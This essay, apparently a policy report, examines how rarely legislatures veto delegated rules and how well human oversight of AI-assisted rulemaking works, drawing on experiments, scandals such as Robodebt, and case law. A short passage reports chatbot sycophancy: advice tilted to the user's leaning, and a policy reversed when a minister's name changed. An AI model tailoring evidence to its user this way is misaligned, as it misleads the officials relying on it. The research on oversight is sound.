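In the 2019–21 session, ministers laid more than 800 of these instruments and MPs debated eight. In five of the eight cases the 40 days had already run out. MPs can still vote against an instrument after the deadline, but ministers might argue that the law no longer obliges them to revoke it. Nobody has tested this, because all six annulments came in time.

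MPs had tabled prayers against only 13 of the instruments, and five of those were never debated. Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, tabled prayers against 11 and got debating time for seven, although recent governments have claimed they always find time for the opposition leader's prayers.

Fox and Fowler blame ministers. The Commons' rules give government business priority, but they don't stop ministers from making time to debate a prayer within the 40 days. This is a fair explanation of the five debates that were late and the five that never took place, but it doesn't directly explain why nobody tabled a prayer against the other 790 or so instruments. MPs may have had no objection to them or may never have read them, and some may have thought a prayer pointless because a government with a majority expects to win the vote.

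The Commons does find time to debate instruments when the law requires a vote. The Hansard Society's *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24* (England, 2024) counts 459 instruments of all kinds in the six months to 8 May 2024, about 18 a week. MPs debated 160 instruments in that session, apparently almost all of them instruments that needed Parliament's approval. But 154 of the debates took place in small committees whose members the party whips effectively choose, so the instruments were not necessarily examined closely.

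### Thirty-three objections in the European Parliament

Until 2006, neither the European Parliament nor the Council, in which ministers represent the member states, could veto the Commission's delegated rules. They then gained a veto on three legal grounds. The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 added a second procedure, for "delegated acts", under which they can object for any reason, normally within four months. An objection needs an absolute majority of members in the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council.

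Kaeding and Stack counted the vetoes under both procedures between 2006 and 2016. The Parliament vetoed 13 measures, less than 0.8% of its files, and the Council vetoed 14, or 0.2%. The percentages are hard to compare because they imply a total of at least 1,600 files for the Parliament and about 7,000 for the Council, but vetoes were very rare on either basis.

*Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking* (Kaeding, 2017) reports that the Commission sent 545 delegated acts to the European Parliament and the Council from December 2009 to April 2017. The Parliament vetoed six (1.1%) and the Council two (0.4%). Neither used the veto much more than under the older procedure, even though they no longer had to base their objections on particular legal grounds.

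Kaeding also found that the Parliament considered objections to 33 of the 545 acts. Of these objections, 16 failed in committee, 11 failed in the full Parliament and six succeeded. The successful ones included objections to acts on cadmium in lighting, baby food and a list of high-risk countries outside the EU. About a third of the objections that reached the full Parliament therefore succeeded, so the Commission had much more reason to worry about a veto than British ministers did.

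Governments in the Council seem to object mainly when a rule affects them directly. One of their two vetoes was of a rule on access to a restricted service of Europe's satellite navigation system, because they wanted more freedom to organise their own authorities.

### From *Chadha* to the Congressional Review Act

Congress had its legislative vetoes for nearly 50 years but rarely used them, according to Kaeding and Stack. The Supreme Court struck them down in *INS v. Chadha* because it regarded such a veto as legislation, which both houses must pass and the president must have the chance to reject.

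Congress tried to recover some of its power with the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Agencies have to send their new rules to both houses, which can pass a resolution of disapproval. A resolution that becomes law cancels the rule and forbids the agency to issue one that is "substantially the same" unless Congress specifically allows it. For a limited period, the Senate can pass the resolution by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually needs to end a filibuster. Cramer (2026), a Republican senator writing in a Harvard law journal, quotes three senators who explained the purpose in 1996: "If these concerns are sufficiently serious, Congress can stop the rule."

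Congress can seldom overturn a rule by resolution without the president's signature, because it rarely overrides a veto. American Action Forum, a think tank that tracks these resolutions, points out that presidents are very unlikely to sign one against a rule from their own administration. The best opportunity comes just after an election, when a new president's party also controls Congress. The new Congress gets a full new period to review rules that agencies issued in about the last 60 working days of the previous one.

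Figures from Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* show that signatures and vetoes up to 11 December 2025 follow this pattern.

| President | Resolutions signed | Resolutions vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 1 | 0 |
| Barack Obama | 0 | 5 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 16 | 1 |
| Joe Biden | 3 | 11 |
| Donald Trump, second term | 22 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 17 |

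Trump signed 38 of the 42 resolutions, nearly all of them against decisions made under his predecessors. One exception was a rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an independent agency, issued during his first year in office. Presidents vetoed 17 resolutions, none of which took effect.

Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Congressional Review Act* (2025) reports that agencies submitted 91,730 final rules between March 1996 and mid-2025, about 60 a week. In that time, members of Congress introduced 506 resolutions of disapproval, and 36 became law, overturning 0.04% of the rules. The foundation supports a bill that would require Congress to approve major rules, so it has an interest in stressing how little Congress uses its present powers. But the total number of rules comes from the database of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office. The total presumably includes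 many routine rules that no politician would want to debate.

### Reopening old decisions

Republicans in Congress have recently used the Congressional Review Act against decisions that seemed to fall outside its scope. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* finds that nine of the 22 repeals in 2025 did not follow the traditional procedure.

Three of the nine cancelled federal permission for California to set stricter vehicle emission standards. The GAO and the Senate's official adviser on procedure had both concluded that these permissions were not rules under the Act, but the Senate went ahead. The other six cancelled plans for managing public land, the oldest from 2022. The agency had never sent the plans to Congress because it did not think they counted as rules, so the time limit for reviewing them had never started. When the GAO decided that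 they did count, the Senate treated the date of that decision as the start of the time limit.

Congress overturned another old decision in 2026, a 20-year ban on new mining leases in part of a Minnesota forest. The resolution passed the House 214 to 208 and the Senate 50 to 49, according to LegiPlex, which tracks legislation. The president signed it on 27 April, bringing the total to at least 43 repeals. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) notes that agencies have left many past guidance documents and similar decisions unsubmitted, and that Congress could now overturn those too.

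More repeals may follow soon. On 3 December 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to overturn federal approval of California's pollution limits for ships in port, according to Incumbent's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026). Congress also voted against a similar approval for harbour craft. But a federal court had already found that the administration acted unlawfully in submitting the approvals for review, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Blasts Senate Republicans Over Vote to Overturn California Port Air Rules* (2026).

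Resolutions can fail even when the president would probably sign them. In June 2026 the Senate's deadline of 60 working days passed before it had voted on a resolution against the management plan for Grand Staircase-Escalante, a protected area in Utah. Supporters did not have the 60 votes they then needed, according to NRDC's *Effort to Repeal Grand Staircase-Escalante Management Plan Fails in Congress*. They may also have lacked a simple majority, so the resolution might have failed even if the Senate had voted in time.

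GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* (2026) observes that the Act may play a different role as Democrats prepare to take control of Congress after the 2026 midterm elections. Democrats could pass resolutions against the Trump administration's rules, but Trump could veto the resolutions. Presidential vetoes might then increase while the number of repeals stayed the same.

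### Concessions or lack of time?

The records cover different procedures and periods, so the percentages below do not rank the legislatures by strength.

| Who can veto | Period | Measures | Vetoes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons (made negative instruments) | 2019–21 session | Over 800 | 0 | 0% |
| European Parliament (delegated acts) | December 2009 to April 2017 | 545 | 6 | 1.1% |
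| Council of the EU (delegated acts) | December 2009 to April 2017 | 545 | 2 | 0.4% |
| US Congress, with the president's signature | March 1996 to mid-2025 | 91,730 | 36 | 0.04% |

Kaeding and Stack think legislatures may have considerable influence even though they rarely use their vetoes. A member who wants a veto has to understand a technical measure, persuade a committee and assemble a majority before the deadline. Officials dislike public defeats, and the Commission especially dislikes them because its democratic legitimacy is weak. Both sides therefore have reason to settle in private. Fox and Fowler's account of Britain is less reassuring, because ministers who can prevent a timely debate have little need to settle.

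Kaeding and Stack's argument works only if a veto remains likely enough to worry officials. If vetoes are so much trouble that members hardly ever attempt them, the Commission has less reason to make concessions to avoid one. A veto may be likely enough in the European Parliament, where about a third of the attempts that reached a vote in the full chamber succeeded. By 2021, the Commons had not vetoed a rule for more than 40 years.

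Kaeding describes two cases in which the Commission did make concessions. One parliamentary committee drafted an objection to a measure on animal testing, and another drafted one to a measure on seatbelts for children in aeroplanes. Both withdrew their objections before the committee vote, after the Commission indicated that it would take the changes they wanted into account when it next revised the rules. The concessions therefore concerned only later versions of the rules, and two cases are too few to show how common such deals are.

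These deals also weaken accountability. Kaeding explains that interest groups often tell members of the European Parliament what is wrong with a measure, and that the negotiations that follow are not always public. Kaeding and Stack ask whether this makes it easier for lobbyists to win concessions from the Commission by going through legislators. If it does, the veto could have a large effect on the rules without anyone having to explain them to voters.

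The clearest evidence that officials plan around a veto comes from the United States, but much of it concerns timing. The Biden administration finished its most important rules early in 2024, including limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants, so that the next Congress could not use the fast procedure to overturn them. For later rules, OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, assessed how likely Congress was to disapprove them before deciding whether they should go ahead. The Regulatory Review reports that agencies issued more than 100 of these later major rules, not counting those under court-ordered deadlines, and that Congress overturned only two. Its article, co-written by Richard Revesz, who ran OIRA at the time, counts this as a success for the office.

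Agencies that finish a rule early to escape review are reacting to the veto, but this gives the next Congress nothing it wants. Congress benefited only if OIRA held back or softened some of the later rules, and the number of repeals cannot show whether it did.

In the United States, how often Congress overturns agency rules depends more on whether the president protects the agencies than on private concessions or lack of time. In 2023 and 2024, Congress passed 11 resolutions that Biden vetoed. Members had time to object, and any concessions the agencies had made did not satisfy them. Once a president was willing to sign such resolutions, 22 became law in a single year.

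### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers could start with withdrawn drafts, because if British ministers make concessions, they should sometimes withdraw an instrument after members object and bring back a different policy. England's dashboard shows that ministers withdrew seven of the 459 instruments and had laid six of them again by May 2024. They may only have been correcting errors. A withdrawal would count as a concession only if somebody in Parliament had objected first and the new version differed in substance. Even if all seven met this test, they would amount to 1.5% of the instruments. These figures exclude any changes that ministers made before laying an instrument.

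A researcher could get better evidence by comparing the Commission's texts before and after a parliamentary committee raised a concern, and doing the same for similar texts that no committee mentioned. But the interest group that alerted the committee may also have complained to the Commission, so the Commission might have changed the text anyway. The researcher could therefore also compare the years before and after 2006, when the Parliament gained its veto. If the veto matters, the Commission should have given way to the Parliament more often after that year.

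Lack of time may be the main reason legislatures rarely use their vetoes. If so, guaranteeing every prayer in the Commons a debate within 40 days would probably lead MPs who now consider prayers pointless to table more of them. If MPs still challenged only 13 instruments in 800, lack of time was not what held them back. They might have been satisfied with the rest or might not have read them, and researchers could find out which only by asking them or checking their offices' work.

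### If drafting gets faster

None of these records measures any effect of AI or shows whether software helped to draft a rule. The European count ends in 2017, the count of British debates ends in 2021, and all 22 American repeals in 2025 concerned decisions of the Biden administration. But the two explanations for why vetoes are rarely used lead to different predictions about what would happen if more rules were drafted, and faster.

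If rule-makers now make concessions in advance to avoid a veto, they would have less reason to do so as the number of measures grew. About once a month, the European Parliament's economics committee discusses one or two delegated acts in public, or 12 to 24 a year. The Commission submitted 139 delegated acts in 2016. If 31% of them concerned monetary affairs, the average for the whole period, that would be about 43 acts, and the committee could discuss 28% to 56% of them. If AI helped the Commission write four times as many, the committee could discuss only 7% to 14%. Officials who used to consult the committee's members before settling a text might decide that they no longer needed to.

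Faster drafting could also make officials more willing to grant concessions, since a change that once took weeks to draft might take an afternoon. This would help a committee that the Commission already takes seriously, but it would not give officials a reason to listen to a committee that has no time to object.

If ministers control the timetable and have little to fear from a veto, MPs have less influence to lose. MPs debated eight of about 800 made negative instruments in 2019–21. If ministers had laid 3,200, MPs might still have debated eight, or 0.25% instead of 1%, and ministers would have had little reason to behave differently. The extra 2,400 instruments would still matter to the people who had to obey them, and some would contain mistakes that no MP had looked for.

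In the United States, an administration could use AI to draft rules faster and finish more of them early enough that the next Congress could not review them. For Biden's agencies, the review period began on 16 August 2024. Faster drafting might have let them finish more rules before then, although public comment and White House review would have limited the gain. The next Congress could also use AI to write resolutions, but each resolution can cancel only one rule, and both houses would still have to vote on each.

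## When a human signature counts as a decision

Legislatures rarely stop delegated rules, so the minister or official who signs a rule is usually the last person with a real chance to stop it. Governments that use AI in rulemaking usually promise to keep "a human in the loop", and can cite the signature as proof. The strength of that proof depends on what the person did before signing.

### Deciding, reviewing and signing off

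Suppose an AI system drafts a rule that lorry drivers must rest for 45 minutes, and a minister signs it. The signature looks the same whether the minister decided on the rule, reviewed it or only signed it off. The minister decided if she compared 30, 45 and 60 minutes and picked 45 because the lives saved seemed worth the delays. She reviewed the rule if she took 45 minutes as given, but checked the evidence and would have sent the rule back if it was wrong. She only signed it off if she signed it along with 39 other documents in one morning.

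Review can be enough for accountability. A minister who reviewed the rule can explain why it was acceptable, though perhaps not why 45 minutes was better than 40. A minister who only signed off on it has to ask somebody else why it was acceptable.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two conditions for real human control. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to people's reasons, and "tracing" requires that the behaviour can be traced to someone who understood the system and could influence it. The book's example of failure is an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The system denied food despite the constitution's commitment to provide it, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible. A minister's name on a rule does not satisfy tracing if the minister neither understood the rule nor could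 have changed it.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. If officials were highly prone to it, most human review would be worthless.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) looked for automation bias in three Dutch experiments about judging teachers. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The first group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the second, so the researchers found no automation bias in this experiment.

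The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept an algorithm's or expert's prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means people adopt advice when it fits their stereotypes. When they repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, they found neither bias. The repeat took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

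These experiments show that people do not trust algorithms more than experts. They are weaker evidence on whether people trust both too much, because someone who followed all advice blindly would treat the two alike.

Dutch police officers in the 2023 experiment *‘Just like I thought’* also followed advice from a mock predictive policing system when it matched their professional judgement, and explaining the advice did not affect their trust. Such officers would catch some of a system's mistakes, but they would also reject good advice when their own judgement was wrong.

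Chatbots can make this worse by adapting to the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 10,000 interactions, in which an ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's initial leaning. In some tests by AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making, changing the minister's name in a prompt reversed the policy the chatbot presented as based on the best evidence.

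In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would catch a chatbot's wrong suggestions. They gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps, which help poor American households buy food. Thirty-one caseworkers answered alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers set in advance how many suggestions were wrong, from none to 21.

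| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The chatbots' suggestions helped caseworkers on average, but the caseworkers' estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its real accuracy. They reported following about 70% of suggestions. On easy questions, which most unaided caseworkers got right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

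Caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Even when the chatbot was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. That result alone might seem to justify removing the caseworkers and letting the chatbot answer, but the agency would then need another way to notice if the chatbot got worse.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found too much scepticism. Members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. That comparison depends partly on how often the advice was correct, because people can ignore correct advice only when they get it. The cadets' lower rate may reflect their training, although they differ from the public in other ways.

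The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the outcome. If so, a minister who expects hard questions in parliament may read a file more carefully than one who does not.

Officials' opinion of a tool is a poor guide to how much it helps them. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. The software suggested points to investigate and drafted questions for claimants and employers, which the officials could edit. The officials rated the software highly, and the questions were much better than those in past cases. But a control group working without AI in the same test did just as well and was just as fast.

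Comparable experiments on elected politicians are hard to find, and the nearest evidence concerns how they interpret ordinary information. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians evidence on policy questions and found that they interpreted it in line with their existing attitudes. Giving them more evidence strengthened this tendency. Politicians may therefore be especially prone to selective adherence, but we cannot infer from this study how often they would catch a chatbot's mistake.

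Some politicians already sign text that AI helped to write. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* reports that researchers found AI-assisted content in 243 British parliamentary motions, and that AI helped produce nearly 10% of Swedish motions in the 2025–26 session. These figures do not show how carefully the members checked the text.

### Green's case against relying on a human check

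Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that such policies can do more harm than good:

1. People cannot do the checking that the policies expect of them.
2. The promise of a human check nevertheless makes flawed or controversial systems seem acceptable, so agencies adopt systems they should have rejected.
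3. When a system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to be checking it.

Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the task and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this case before the agency could use the system.

Even a weak check reduces mistakes if the department would have used the system anyway, but promising one can lead to more mistakes if it persuades the department to replace a better procedure. Suppose a benefits system makes 100 mistakes a month and reviewers catch 30, leaving 70. If the department would otherwise have kept an old procedure that made 40 mistakes, the promise of human review has led to 30 more. Green's argument therefore depends on how often such promises change what governments adopt, which experiments on individual reviewers cannot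 measure.

The experiments only partly support Green's first step. The Los Angeles caseworkers were bad at spotting errors, but the police officers and cadets did not simply obey the machine. Other researchers think better working conditions would make reviewers effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements from earlier work. A reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and the right intentions, including the motivation to do the job attentively. A minister with 500 measures a year usually has the power, but may lack the knowledge and the energy.

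Lack of time is often the main obstacle to careful review. Hindi (2025), in the university news item *Green*, quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, adds that even reviewers who start well can become less careful out of habit. In Spatola's own research, people increasingly relied on systems that gave them direct answers, then missed even obvious errors when those systems went wrong.

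Even supporters of human oversight accept much of this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which offers a framework for making oversight effective, repeats Green's warning about an illusion of control and says it is hard to test whether oversight meets legal requirements. According to the OECD's *AI in Government*, Britain's Cabinet Office has developed a toolkit for finding hidden risks in staff's use of AI because human oversight and other safeguards can be insufficient. In a case involving 6,000 government staff, the toolkit helped identify biased messaging.

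Green's proposal would let elected officials examine one system and the evidence about its reviewers, instead of thousands of outputs. They would have to do this again whenever the system changed substantially.

### Whether people feel in control

Citizens may feel they have lost control even when a system works well. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* includes an experiment in which 1,198 people in Britain read descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some descriptions human officials did the work, and in others AI helped with it. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the country was losing control of important government decisions and that anonymous forces were deciding things that affected their lives.

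The average was 4.14 when humans did the work. A description of AI's benefits raised the average by 0.36, even though it raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. Some participants also read that the government might become dependent on AI, that its decisions would be hard to challenge, or that nobody could easily see how it reached them. Each of these warnings raised the average to about 5.4 and reduced trust.

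The large increases may not be specific to AI, because no participants read about human officials with the same faults. A tax office run by people might have alarmed them just as much if no one could understand or challenge its decisions. The experiment also did not compare AI with and without a human reviewer, so it cannot show whether a signature would have reassured anyone.

### What ministers knew about two failures

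Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government reclaimed welfare payments through a scheme that became notorious as Robodebt. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. The software spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any mismatch with the income people had reported as a possible debt.

Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and properly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging their income over the whole year made it look as if they had earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. They had to prove otherwise, sometimes with years-old payslips. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week because staff no longer investigated each mismatch first.

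Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow this use of averaging. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, approved a briefing that said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet weeks later said no new legislation was needed. A royal commission found in 2023 that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding.

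Complaints, press reports and an ombudsman's investigation followed in 2017, but the government did not obtain the Solicitor-General's opinion until September 2019. It stopped relying on averaging that November, and later repaid or cancelled well over A$1 billion in debts. By the time the commission reported, Morrison had served as prime minister and lost an election. An official inquiry later found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct.

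In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority accused thousands of parents of fraud and often made them repay a whole year's benefits over a small error. It also used a model that scored applications for risk, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. An official checked the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation for the scores, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

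Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised in March 2017 that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Senior officials did not act on her memo, which became public only in 2020. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families in August 2017, so ministers had a public warning even if the internal one never reached them. The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019. Mark Rutte's whole government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, after a parliamentary committee had condemned ministers, parliament and the courts. Rutte's party won the most seats in that election, and he became prime minister again.

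An Australian minister approved a document that contained the warning, while in the Netherlands an important warning reached officials but not ministers. Ministers in both countries eventually had to explain themselves, but only years after families had received the demands. The Dutch government resigned as a consequence, but parents did not learn from the resignation who had known what.

Both systems were simple automation. Robodebt did arithmetic that anyone could have checked by hand, and the Dutch model only chose which applications officials should look at. Making the systems easier to understand would therefore not have been enough unless someone with authority also asked whether they were lawful and acted on the answer.

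### Legal tests for individual cases

Courts and legislatures have mostly asked what counts as a human decision in disputes about one person's loan, tax or benefits.

EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A German woman invoked this law after a lender refused her a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could avoid explaining the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could avoid explaining it because it did not know how the score worked. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked for real authority, not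 just formal authority.

The ruling also affects public bodies. If a benefits office almost always follows a risk score, an official's signature may not take the decision outside the law. European regulators had already warned that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. People subject to such a decision can make their case, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The Act does not fully define meaningful involvement, but it requires considering how far the decision relied on profiling. It also lets ministers specify which cases count, through regulations that Parliament must approve.

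Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people in charge of them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. The list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets public benefits, but not drafting general rules. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and both the European Parliament and the Council backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses.

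Germany restricts full automation more directly. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue an administrative act without human involvement only if another law permits it and the authority has no discretion. Software alone could set a fee from a table, but could not decide whether a family deserved an exception. The section applies only to full automation, so it does not protect discretion when an official clicks "approve" on each case, even if the official never disagrees.

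Australia's Pintarich case shows that a strict definition of "decision" can hurt citizens. In 2014 the tax office sent Pintarich a template-generated letter that appeared to say that paying about A$839,000 by a certain date would settle the debt, including interest. Pintarich paid, and the office then demanded more than A$300,000 in interest. In 2018 a majority of the Federal Court's full bench held that the letter was not a binding decision to waive the interest, because a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion and nobody had. Justice Kerr dissented, warning that automated systems were already challenging this idea of a decision. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's.

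### Legal tests that reach general rules

Lorry drivers who must obey an AI-drafted rule on breaks can't rely on most of these laws, because the rule is not a decision about an individual driver. The laws that do cover general rules set different tests.

British law has long accepted that ministers do not personally make most of the decisions issued in their name. In the Carltona case of 1943, the owners of a food factory objected that an official, not the minister, had decided to requisition it. The Court of Appeal held that officials may normally exercise their minister's powers, because government could not otherwise function and the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. Applying this doctrine to software would be a large step, because software is not an official whose judgement the minister has chosen to trust.

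Some decisions must be made by the minister personally, even when the law lets someone else sign the order. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. A junior minister had signed the order detaining Adams, as the law allowed. But the Court held that the order was invalid because the Secretary of State had to consider the case personally, and there was no evidence that he had.

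In a 2005 case about a general rule banning kava-kava, a herbal remedy, the Court of Appeal held that a minister cannot be assumed to know everything that officials know. The minister must receive enough information to make an informed judgement, but not every detail. The court upheld the ban. On this reasoning, a rule could be unlawful if the summary given to the minister left out something obviously important, whether a civil servant or an AI system wrote the summary.

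American courts focus on an agency's reasons. They can strike down a rule, or the repeal of one, as "arbitrary" if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or failed to connect the facts with its choice. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. Courts could reject an AI-drafted repeal that overlooked an obvious alternative on the same ground.

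*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* points out that courts can also strike down a rule if the agency fails to respond to significant comments. It recommends that agencies produce no more AI text than their staff can check. A lawyer can check that a rule fits one judgment, for example, but checking that it fits every relevant judgment could take as long as doing the research from scratch.

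American judges seldom ask whether the person who signed a rule had read it. In 1936 the Supreme Court reviewed an order by the agriculture secretary capping agents' fees at the Kansas City stockyards and declared, "The one who decides must hear." But when the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said the secretary should not have had to testify about how he reached his decision. Judges make exceptions if there is strong evidence of bad faith. In 2019 the Court rejected the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because that reason seemed contrived.

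A language model can write thorough reasons for almost any rule, so an agency might satisfy the courts even if no one there has thought the reasons through. Challengers would need evidence that this had happened, and the Department of Transportation's policy of deleting prompts after seven days would make such evidence harder to find.

| Legal test | Individual cases | General rules | What it examines |
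|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA ruling | Yes | No | Whether a score in effect settles the outcome |
| Britain's "meaningful human involvement" | Yes | No | Whether a person took a real part |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Yes, for listed uses | No | Whether people can understand and override the system |
| Germany's section 35a | Yes | No | Whether the law allows full automation |
| Pintarich | Yes | Untested | Whether anyone reached a conclusion |
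| Carltona doctrine | Yes | Yes | Whether the right person used the power |
| Kava-kava case | Yes | Yes | Whether the minister knew enough |
| US reasoned decision-making | Yes | Yes | Whether the stated reasons stand up |

### Signs of real review

Time is the easiest sign of real review to record. A reviewer who reads a page in two minutes needs two hours for a 60-page rule, so a log showing the file open for only five minutes would rule out real review. A longer time is much weaker evidence that real review took place. The caseworkers studied by Gosciak and colleagues took a median of 37 seconds a question with suggestions and 38 without, yet the suggestions changed many of their answers. Magesh and colleagues also recorded how officials edited the AI's text, which helps distinguish someone who worked on a draft from someone who just left it open.

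A refusal rate, like a count of vetoes, is hard to interpret without knowing which drafts a minister refused. If the minister refuses 10% of the faulty drafts and 9% of the sound ones, the refusals have little to do with quality.

A department can estimate how many faults its minister's office misses by planting errors in drafts. Suppose it puts one serious fault into each of 20 drafts, and the office catches 12 of them, or 60%. Over the same period, the office also finds 30 genuine faults. If genuine faults are as hard to spot as planted ones, there were probably about 50, of which about 20 got through. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, such as a missing exemption or an unlawful power, because catching spelling mistakes would prove little. Someone must also keep a list of the planted faults and remove them all before the rule takes effect. Spatola recommends testing whether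 people can still detect failures after repeated use of a system, which would show whether habit had made them less attentive.

Written reasons are more useful if the reviewer records them before seeing the system's own. A minister could note which length of break seems best and why, then read the recommendation and explain any change of mind. A parliamentary committee could ask which alternative the minister rejected, who would lose from the rule, and what evidence would have led the minister to refuse. Follow-up questions matter because an AI system can also prepare the minister's opening answer.

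Reviewers who know how the department measures them can leave files open longer or refuse a few harmless drafts to appear careful. Catching planted errors is harder to fake, as long as the reviewers do not know which drafts contain them.

Parliament also needs the results soon enough to act on them. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that a parliament that checks oversight only once a session "is reviewing a historical record". A British committee that received monthly figures could still re-examine instruments within their 40-day scrutiny period.

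## Which politicians gain or lose power when policy work is automated

When a minister signs a rule without examining it, someone else has effectively decided what it contains, possibly whoever trained the drafting software or wrote its instructions. Automation can therefore move power from one politician to another, as well as from politicians to machines.

Automating policy work can affect an elected leader's power over officials, the legislature's power over the executive, and the people's power over the state. Suppose a transport minister installs software that makes every regional office apply the rules on lorry drivers' breaks exactly as she wants. She gains power over her officials. Parliament loses some power over her if those officials used to tell it about problems. Drivers may gain power because control moves from officials they could never vote against to a minister whose party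 they can vote against. But they may lose power if they cannot find out what the software does.

### The case for more obedient officials

Some people would expect this minister's software to make government more accountable:

1. Voters choose the leader, and nobody votes for officials.
2. Officials make most decisions, and often depart from what the leader wants.
3. A system trained on the leader's preferences could bring those decisions closer to them.
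4. Government would then do more of what voters chose, and voters would know whom to blame for it.

Rozenshtein sets out an American version of this argument in order to attack it. The argument builds on unitary executive theory, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore control everyone who uses it. The Supreme Court has supported this theory in recent cases by pointing out that the entire nation elects the president.

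US presidents have limited control over the agencies they lead. A president has nearly three million civilian employees in some 400 agencies, and can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues personally. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders as president and find that nothing happened. Some officials resist, but many don't know what the president would want.

Rozenshtein thinks existing AI could estimate what the president would want officials to decide. Developers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and officials would check their decisions against it. The president could then have an "opinion" on organic food labels or wetland permits without having thought about them. White House staff would periodically show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct the model.

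The argument applies to some extent in Britain too. If officials more often did what the minister wanted, it would be fairer to blame the minister for the results.

The first premise is weaker, because voters elect the legislature too. Officials who apply an Act of Congress against the president's wishes may still be carrying out a democratic decision. Voters also choose between a few candidates based on a few big issues, so a president's victory is very little evidence of what they want on food labels.

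### Decisions that nobody made

Accountability requires someone who can explain a decision. Suppose the model approves a new food label because the label fits the president's remarks about farming. If a congressional committee asks why this label is better than the old one, the president has no answer. The software can show that the president would probably have agreed, but that doesn't explain why the label is better.

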